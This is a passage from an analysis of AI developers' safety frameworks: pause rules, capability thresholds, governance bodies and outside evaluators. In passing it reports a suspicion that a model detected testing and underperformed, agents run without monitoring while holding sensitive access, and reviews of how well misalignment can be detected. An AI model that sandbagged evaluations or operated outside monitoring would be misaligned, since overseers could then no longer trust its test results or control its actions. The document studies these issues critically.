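A strict reader could object that all development should have stopped until OpenAI had a Critical standard comparable to its detailed one for High models. OpenAI could argue that the August controls were the required standard, since the rule requires it only to specify a standard, not to publish it in the framework. It could also argue that the duty to halt hadn't begun on August 7, when it had only failed to rule out Critical capability. It didn't conclude that Astra had reached the threshold until September 1.

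The second answer is weaker than it looks, because the framework also calls for additional safeguards when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical. But that passage requires protection during development, not a complete stop. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. That seems about right, since the rule required OpenAI to act but let it decide how much work to stop.

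OpenAI seems not to have made the expected update to its framework before releasing Astra, and may not have made it since. It released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The April 2025 framework was still the newest known version in early December. OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update, so it didn't break a firm commitment. But it reached its highest danger level, judged the safeguards and released the model under a framework it had planned to replace first.

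### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI's framework allows it to put a model in its most dangerous category, "Critical", and release it to the public two days later. The category describes what a model can do without enough protection, and OpenAI may release such a model if it decides that the safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

The safeguards made the product worse for some customers. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest cyber tools and warned that its filters might mistake legitimate work for misuse. A false alarm could slow or stop a long task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. Users of OpenAI's own apps might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but the task would stop for businesses that had built Astra into their software. These drawbacks continue after the release,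 whereas a research pause ends.

OpenAI's conduct over Astra is the best example so far of a developer taking a capability threshold seriously. The company had described the danger more than a year earlier, and it restricted its own work when a model came close to the threshold, before it was sure the model had reached it. It did not wait for a rival to make the same promise or invoke its competitor clause. This fits the view that the rule was a deliberate policy, and it counts against a simple race to the bottom.

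Signaling probably played a part too. OpenAI gave the story to Axios before anyone else and told the White House about the delay. After the Hugging Face incident it needed to look careful, and a strict response to the next danger was a good way to do so. The precautions could still have been sincere, but OpenAI might have been less strict if that incident hadn't happened.

The missing Critical standard looks more like unfinished work, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both left the safeguards for their highest levels until later, when they hoped to know more. Anthropic withdrew its commitment before reaching that point, while OpenAI kept its rule and worked out under pressure what it meant. An outsider comparing the two frameworks in 2025 would have found a promise to stop in both, and could hardly have predicted either company's response.

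### Anthropic delays a model it was free to train

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei added that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects.

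No published rule seems to have required the delay. By November Anthropic had met the threshold at which the promises in Appendix A can apply, but the first depends on a clear lead, and Amodei described a race in which American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The second applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make a convincing case for safety, and it hasn't claimed to have such evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the delay as one of several voluntary first steps that the company hopes to formalize over time.

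Amodei called six weeks very substantial, and for the company it probably is. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could use up nearly half of its lead. A company that only postponed a training run could regain some of that time by having its best engineers make the run more efficient. Anthropic gave up part of that advantage by moving 100 employees, including some of its best engineers, to safety work.

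Delaying a large training run may hurt Anthropic much more than it helps everyone else. A company can keep improving its methods during the delay, and its rivals don't have to wait. A six-week delay at one developer could therefore postpone dangerous capabilities across the industry by much less than six weeks.

That would fit Anthropic's argument in February that one company acting alone can't do much about the overall risk. But six weeks of extra work could still achieve Anthropic's stated aim of better protecting the next model's weights and improving its alignment, even if the industry as a whole barely slowed down.

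### The 14-day wait

Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve future ones. AI developers increasingly use their own models for research, so each new model can help build the next. The wait gives people time to look for problems before a new model influences its successors.

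The direct loss is probably modest, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Suppose the new model would let them work 20% faster (an invented number). In 14 days with the old model, they would do just under 12 days' work at the new model's pace, so Anthropic would lose about two days per model. The loss would grow as models took over more of the research, which is also when two weeks of checking would be most valuable.

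The waiting period is much closer to a real rule than the training delay, because it is supposed to apply to every new frontier model and an insider could easily check whether the company had kept to it. If Anthropic writes it into the Responsible Scaling Policy, the policy will again include a pause, though a small automatic one rather than the large conditional one that Anthropic removed.

### A demonstration, by Anthropic's own account

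Amodei openly wants the company's actions to be noticed. He presents them as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", meaning the principles he wants Congress to write into law. The signaling view is therefore at least partly right about November, but the delay is also a costly signal. A developer that didn't care about safety would have little reason to give up six weeks of training to support a bill that might never pass.

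The delay is harder to explain as a signal to investors, because Anthropic announced it 11 days after its stock market debut, when it had already raised the money. If Anthropic had thought caution would attract investors, it would have done better to announce the delay before the debut. It may have thought caution would deter them, or the decision may not have been ready.

Amodei also describes how an example like this might spread. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Competition for scarce researchers would then raise safety standards, as competition for California's car buyers did for exhaust limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates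 may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. He also thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", so a race to match them could speed up AI development without making it safe.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on joint action by proposing shared safety checks. The proposal requires little of OpenAI until other companies accept it, so it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own pause in August.

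### Promises as evidence of conduct

In 2026, Anthropic's framework was a poor guide to what the company's leaders were willing to do. By the end of November, the company had paused general release of new frontier models and delayed training the next one, even though the obvious prediction after February was that it had become less likely to hold back.

Voluntary pauses are a poor guide to whether a company will keep a written promise to pause, because they happen only when its leaders want to pause. A written promise is meant for times when the leaders would rather go ahead, such as when a model is ready and a rival is about to release something better. Anthropic hasn't yet publicly faced such a situation under its new policy. It also now has outside shareholders, and its next chief executive may not share Amodei's views.

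Anthropic's broadest current promise to stop appears in Amodei's November essay, not in its framework. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well mean it, but the sentence includes no threshold or test, and nobody outside the company could show that the condition had been met. The old pause commitment was vague about the highest levels of danger, but critics could at least point to a model and ask where its safeguards were.

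A written rule also lets other people plan. A rival that would pause if everyone else did can agree to match a rule, but knowing that Anthropic's leaders felt cautious in November gives it little to plan around.

The 2026 pauses were too short to show what OpenAI or Anthropic would do if safety required it to stop for a year. OpenAI suspended one kind of training for two weeks and released Astra less than a month after its first warning. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks. Under Anthropic's old promise, a pause would have lasted until the safeguards were adequate, however long that took.

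January will be a useful test of how Anthropic decides that a pause is over. In the paragraph announcing the delay, Amodei said pretraining would start that month but gave no standard that the company had to meet first. If Anthropic explains what it improved and why that is now enough, other developers could adopt the same standard. If it extends the delay because the work isn't finished, that would be better evidence of its seriousness than the original six-week delay. If it starts on schedule without explanation, outsiders won't know whether the wait made the model any safer.

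## Whether differing thresholds can be compared

A company with a strict pause rule may never have to use it if its capability thresholds are high or vague enough. Outsiders comparing two developers' promises therefore also have to compare the thresholds that trigger them, which is hard because two thresholds for the same danger can measure different things.

### Three approaches to hacking

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defines its threshold by consequences. A model meets it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

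Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In its 2025 policy, it acknowledged that hacking abilities could pose serious risks but put off setting a threshold, and it dropped the category in version 3.0.

Suppose a new model can break into the networks of medium-sized businesses without human help, but each break-in takes $200,000 of computing power, more than a criminal could expect to extort from the victim. A year later the same break-in costs $2,000. (Both prices are invented.)

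| Threshold | At $200,000 a break-in | At $2,000 a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Met | Met |
| Google DeepMind | Probably not met | Probably met |
| Anthropic | None | None |

The model's abilities are the same in both columns. OpenAI would have to act a year before Google, although neither company is necessarily more cautious about harm.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from April 2026. Testers had two new models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview would also have met OpenAI's definition of High, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because that policy had no threshold for it to cross.

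Anterola and colleagues think this shows why developers need a common threshold. But Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview from the general public, a stricter precaution than OpenAI took with GPT-5.5. This is the opposite of what one would have predicted from the two companies' cyber thresholds.

Anthropic may have left out a cyber threshold deliberately. Its policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, and a wave of hacking might not qualify. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands that argument but still finds it odd to exclude cyber from the main threats. At first, Anthropic had only postponed the decision, in its 2025 policy. But it has revised the policy three times since describing Mythos Preview's hacking abilities and still has not added a cyber threshold, so the omission now looks deliberate.

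### Putting a price on hacking ability

Anterola and colleagues try to make such thresholds comparable by converting them into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average harm from a success. They then estimate how much harm a model would add.

For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, for a total of $100 billion a year. They assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts, 60% of which would succeed, causing another $12 billion of harm. Across ten types of attack, the added harm totals $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through its developer's servers.

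They then adjust the total for how the developer releases the model. They assume that releasing the weights doubles the harm, because anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards. Vetting customers reduces the harm, although less for sophisticated attackers, who can pose as legitimate businesses.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | $135.8 billion |
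| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these totals with $1 billion, a figure taken from state laws on catastrophic risk. To get below that, a developer would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would allow. An auditor can check a developer against that percentage, whereas a company can call almost any arrangement "trusted access".

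The numbers are illustrative estimates by the authors, who started from $500 billion of cybercrime a year, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the number of attempts and the success rate for each of the ten types of attack so that the types would add up to $500 billion. They cite no evidence for the release adjustments. They also set the benefit to defenders at zero, although a model that finds security flaws can help people fix them.

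The dollar total is also a poor way to identify dangerous models, because most of it comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes. By the authors' calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion of harm, putting it far over the $1 billion threshold too.

Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed cyber threshold on whether a model can complete the simulated attack at all with a fixed amount of computing, not on the dollar figure. They suggest that developers strengthen safeguards once a model can do this. Both April models would have crossed the threshold, and no model before 2026 had. Fixing the amount of computing matters because models succeed more often when they can use more of it.

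The paper requires the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. This adds no protection, because with the paper's method the lower end is above zero after any success. It is about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts, so in effect the rule is that one success is enough. That rule is defensible, and its great advantage is that two companies and an outside auditor could all run the same test.

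Even so, it is only a starting point, and the paper suggests higher levels for models that find security flaws on their own or break into well-defended networks. OpenAI's Critical threshold, which Astra met, has no equivalent at Google or Anthropic for an outsider to compare it with.

### Biology has similar wording but little evidence

The companies' lower thresholds for biological weapons are much more alike. Anthropic's covers help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's covers help for novices, and Google DeepMind's covers help for people with low to medium resources.

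Anterola and colleagues couldn't turn the thresholds into a number. They divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing a disease to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If a model raised the chance of good planning from 50% to 100%, but the attacker had only a 1% chance of turning the material into a usable weapon, the overall chance would still be at most 1%. A model's help therefore matters most at the hardest stages, which have the least evidence. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for researchers to estimate the missing numbers from past cases, but they can do this for much of cybercrime.

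Anthropic ran trials to measure how much its models improved people's written protocols, and had set a twofold improvement as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 times and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and underperformed as a result.

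The companies agree less about more advanced weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons under a literal reading of its upper threshold. It thought this reading missed the threshold's intent, and it changed the wording in May. To meet the new version, a model has to replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

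The new wording may well describe the danger better, but Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet just after conceding that models arguably met the old one. Anthropic's answers before and after May address different questions, so an outsider can't compare them directly, let alone compare them with OpenAI's.

### How fast is too fast?

All three companies also have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. These thresholds are easier to compare because each depends on how much AI progress has sped up.

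| Developer and version | Speed of progress | Compared with | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Double | The rate without significant help from AI | No fixed period |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times | 2024 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Not stated |

A model can also meet Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The doubling test is the one that has caused problems. Anthropic defines it as making two years of normal progress in one year. If AI systems normally became 9 times as powerful in a year, measured by computing power and efficiency, they would have to become about 81 times as powerful in a year to meet the test.

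In April, Anthropic settled that its threshold meant a doubling in the pace of progress, and in July it added a second condition. The April version compared the pace only with what Anthropic would have expected without AI. Suppose progress had been running at 10 points a year on some scale and would have slowed to 5, but AI's help kept it at 10. That would count as double under the April version. The July version also requires double the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI was contributing much, which is 10 in this example, so progress would have to reach 20 points a year.

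In July, Anthropic also began to require that continuing the trend seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the April wording required only that it could. Both changes made the threshold harder to meet, and only months later Anthropic announced that it had met it. A company trying to avoid the threshold would hardly have announced this, least of all based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic's own explanation for the changes, that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", is more convincing.

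Anthropic's previous threshold for AI research was no easier to assess. In February 2026, while still using it, Anthropic admitted that confidently concluding a model had not reached it required more subjective judgments than the company would like.

People can agree on a threshold's wording and still disagree about whether a company has met it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic could therefore be well short of a doubling or well past it.

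METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the models Anthropic had on July 15 might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models hadn't. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed it by November. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

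Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's reason, which was to avoid helping other developers speed up. A company can therefore have a numerical threshold that nobody outside it can check.

### A common floor for AI research

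Anterola and colleagues come closest in AI research to finding a minimum threshold that all three companies have in effect accepted. They propose that a developer has crossed it when AI speeds up progress to at least five times its earlier trend for at least three months.

They reach this conclusion by showing that Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests involve the same amount of extra progress. At double speed, Anthropic's test, a company makes 24 months' progress in a year, 12 more than usual. At five times normal speed, OpenAI's test, it makes 15 months' progress in three months, also 12 more than usual. This assumes that OpenAI's "several months" means three and that both companies start from the same normal speed. Google's wording is vague enough to fit either test.

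The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later, a pace of roughly 44 points a year. Anthropic's earlier models had improved by about 16 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as before, well below the proposed floor of five. (The authors read the scores off a chart that Anthropic had made with its own selection of benchmarks, so the figures are approximate.)

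The same 2.7 is above Anthropic's factor of two. That doesn't prove Anthropic had met its threshold in April, because the pace might not have lasted, AI might not have caused it, and Anthropic now uses a stricter baseline. But the two tests can give different results. A company that improved at double speed for years could cross Anthropic's threshold without ever reaching the proposed floor, even though it would eventually make far more than 12 months of extra progress.

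This may make the floor too weak to be much use. A company that crosses it has already made 15 months of progress in three months, so any safeguards it had planned to finish over the following year would already be late. The authors describe their test as conservative because it measures progress the company made before it had its newest model. They also note that a company could delay a release to stay under the limit.

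But the floor has two features that Anthropic's threshold lacks. Its baseline is fixed, so gradual acceleration can't raise the standard for what counts as fast. Outsiders could also calculate the floor from public test scores, at least roughly, without waiting for a company's data.

### What a score of 54% shows

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI, compares whole frameworks rather than individual thresholds. It grades twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

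They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria of equal weight, and one company scored 80% and 0% while another scored 0% and 60%. The companies would average 40% and 30%, but a third company that copied the better practice on each criterion would average 70%. Across all 65 criteria and twelve companies, this combined score was 54%.

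This is good evidence that companies could learn from one another. Even Anthropic could have gained 20 points by copying rivals, and a company would struggle to call a commitment impractical when a competitor had already made it. But companies could learn from these differences even if they weren't deliberate, since twelve teams working in a hurry could also have produced documents with different strengths.

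The scores measure what companies wrote, not how safe they are. A company could raise its score to 54% by rewriting its framework, without changing what its engineers do. Stelling and colleagues mostly graded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and different criteria could change the ranking. One of them had helped write the model framework used as the standard. The scores are also out of date, because Anthropic has rewritten the policy that ranked first.

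A company that copied the best existing practices would score 75% on governance, where the median is 20%. It would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds and has a median of 17%. Companies can borrow committees and audits from older industries, but even the best existing practice for setting thresholds is weak. This suggests that much of the problem is that nobody yet knows how to set them well.

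### Differences that nobody planned

If the science is immature, frameworks could differ without anyone intending it. Two teams that don't know where the danger starts will probably make different guesses. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and Anthropic had been similarly unsure about Claude Opus 4.

Haste probably explains some differences too. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found four places where it had fallen short of the text. Two involved ambiguous wording. In one, the company finished its tests three days late under a rule that hadn't clearly defined the interval between tests. Anthropic was the most experienced company at writing frameworks, so a team drafting its first one to meet the Seoul commitments is unlikely to have left fewer ambiguities.

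Other differences look like drafting habits. Google DeepMind used the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" for both hacking and biological weapons, which suggests it used a template. OpenAI measured a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, but set no such baseline for hacking. If OpenAI had a considered view about baselines, we would expect it to apply that view to both risks or explain the exception.

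A company's business model can also affect where its thresholds should be. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter later or cut off a dangerous customer, but one that publishes the weights can't take them back. Anterola and colleagues estimate that publishing a model's weights leads to about three and a half times as much harm as offering the model on the developer's servers with filters. The exact ratio is a guess, but the direction is plausible. Two equally careful companies could therefore choose different thresholds because they release their models differently, and a lawmaker who gave both the same threshold might be too strict with one or too lenient with the other.

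The trouble with this explanation is that people can apply it to any clause whose origin they don't know. One test is whom the supposed accidents help. Real accidents should sometimes make a policy stricter than the company wanted, as Anthropic's placeholder threshold for models that copy themselves did. If nearly all the vague clauses gave companies more freedom, it would be hard to believe that carelessness alone produced them.

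### Do companies explain their thresholds?

A company that chose a threshold deliberately should be able to explain the choice. No published study seems to have counted how often companies do this. The nearest evidence is that all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and without that definition it is hard to justify any particular threshold. Anterola and colleagues think that companies set their thresholds ad hoc, with "limited justification".

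Anthropic explains its choices more than most developers do, especially when it changes something. For example, it says it tests for automated AI research before automated research in other fields because AI systems are probably better at it and it is easier to measure. But Anthropic doesn't explain in its policy why it sets the threshold at double the usual pace rather than one and a half times or triple.

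A researcher could use public documents to count how many thresholds have a stated reason, and record when the company first gave each reason. The dates would matter as much as the total, because a reason first given when a model was about to cross the threshold could be an excuse. A missing reason would be harder to interpret, since the company may have left it out on its lawyers' advice.

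## What the governance bodies can do and whether promises are kept

Even when a threshold is precise, someone has to judge whether a model has crossed it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive usually makes or shares the final decision, although the companies' governance bodies have very different names.

### Who decides

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
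| Anthropic | Internal experts, usually with some outside feedback | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must both approve if the argument relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board, which can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind | Not named | An "appropriate governance function" | Not named |

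Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, checks major contracts against it and handles reports of violations. When a Risk Report is ready, the officer and the chief executive decide whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead with any training or release that depends on it. They normally tell the board and the Trust afterward. Anthropic doesn't say in its policy what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

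OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, can recommend a release, more testing or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership decides. The Preparedness Framework also lets the board reverse that decision. Almost any company's board can overrule its chief executive, so this power doesn't by itself make OpenAI's arrangement stronger than Anthropic's. A framework adds more when it requires management to get the board's approval first, as Anthropic's does in one situation.

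Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named three internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that might approve its response to a dangerous model. The current version names none, so outsiders can't hold Google to using them.

xAI relied on individuals instead. Its 2025 framework calls for a "risk owner" for each area, such as weapons or hacking. This makes it clear whom to blame, which isn't always true of a committee, but a risk owner works for the same managers who want to release the model.

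### What the Trust can do

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to order an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic picks. The reviewers receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving theirs, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

By then, the chief executive and the officer have usually made their decision. The Trust can therefore use a review to embarrass management, but not to stop a release. Anthropic says it will try to move toward finishing these reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would give a negative review a better chance of changing the outcome.

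A review is required when a report on a "highly capable" model omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can decide on its own that a report omits such information. Anthropic has already met the threshold that defines "highly capable", so this rule should soon matter.

The Trust doesn't control the policy, though. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Under the policy, the board could take back the April powers even if the Trust objected. The Trust's main protection is the right, which Anthropic gave it when setting it up in 2023, to choose a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Directors chosen by the Trust would probably hesitate to weaken it.

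### Choice or legal form?

Some of these differences follow from how the companies are structured. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. Anthropic has no nonprofit above it, so its founders had to create the Trust. Google DeepMind is part of a very large public company, where a trust that oversaw only the AI work would be hard to fit in.

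But legal form mostly determines which bodies a company has available, and the company decides what they can do. Anthropic gave the Trust new powers in April without changing its legal structure, which suggests someone had thought about what the Trust lacked. Any of these companies could appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer or let someone outside management order a review. None seems to have explained publicly why its arrangement should work better than a rival's. A lawmaker can find some deliberate choices here, but hardly a well-developed disagreement among the companies about who should decide.

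### Has a governance body ever said no?

There seems to be no public case of a framework's governance body blocking or delaying a model against management's wishes.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped it over safety concerns that researchers had raised, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), an automated summary of coverage by 15 outlets. Cancelling a model is a real sacrifice, and the case suggests that safety researchers can change a major decision. But it isn't evidence that the Safety Advisory Group or the board can, because the summary doesn't attribute the decision to either.

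In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive for reasons unrelated to any safety framework, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. A board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may still be unable to enforce the dismissal if staff and investors take his side.

The lack of public cases doesn't prove that the governance bodies are powerless. A committee might quietly send a model back for more testing, or engineers might drop a plan because they expect the committee to reject it. Developers could remove some of this uncertainty by publishing how often their safety bodies advised against a release and how often management released the model anyway.

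### How companies did on their White House promises

The most systematic evidence on whether companies keep their promises concerns an older set. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as testing, security and labeling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept its commitments. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

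The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%.

Companies scored highest on labeling AI-generated images and audio, at 92%. Half of them didn't make models that produce such content and mostly got the points anyway, but the other half still averaged 84%, better than on any other commitment.

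The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven of them got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% can be right, because with eleven zeros and no score above 67%, the average could be at most 21%.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But each measure they looked for had been disclosed by at least one company, so secrecy probably doesn't explain all the zeros.

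Every company reported what its models could do, which customers want to know anyway. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams with enough resources or authority. This fits the signaling view, since companies did best where buyers were paying attention. The gap may also reflect vague wording, because "empowering" a team is much harder to score than publishing a list of abilities.

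The study leaves open whether the promises changed anything. The White House created no way to monitor them, and the companies might have done the same things without promising.

### Late documents and admitted lapses

Researchers haven't scored the safety frameworks in the same way, but some failures are public. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months, but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. Critics said the delay broke Google's promises of openness, while Google called the early release experimental. In the first year of its framework, Anthropic completed tests behind schedule, a smaller failure of the same kind.

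Anthropic has also admitted to lapses more serious than a late document. Mowshowitz lists some from the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In one, AI agents ran without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. In another, Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production training run. Outsiders would probably never have learned of either lapse if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it.

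These lapses may not count as broken promises under the current policy. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to report noteworthy deviations. It also says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. Anthropic could therefore drop a safeguard for a while, say so in its next report, and still have kept its word. This rewards honesty, but it also means that Anthropic could keep every promise and still have weaker safeguards than people thought.

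### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

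They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that the public version left out, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk stayed low because the models had limited abilities, a careless company with similar models might have been almost as safe. The absence of a catastrophe up to mid-2026 is then poor evidence that Anthropic's framework works better than anyone else's. The reassurance will also weaken as models improve.

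The review was fairly light, since the researchers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. That is to the company's credit, although readers can't tell how harsh a review would have to be for Anthropic to veto it.

An earlier review was also mixed. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automated AI research but found that the report's evidence alone was not enough to support it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect changes the two had discussed. An outside reviewer can apparently get a company to correct its reasoning, which is useful even if the decision stays the same.

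### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testing used to happen shortly before release, on finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Outsiders who see only the finished model also can't tell whether the company monitors its own use of AI properly or responds to warning signs.

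In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "employee-like" access, and Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave the team's six evaluators equipment and a workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, listed four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

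Three of these arrangements show how much the terms vary.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, almost on a par with Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
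| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

At OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

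Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because it at least shows readers where evidence is missing.

Critics said that OpenAI's program fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation, which might well deter employees from reporting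 something embarrassing.

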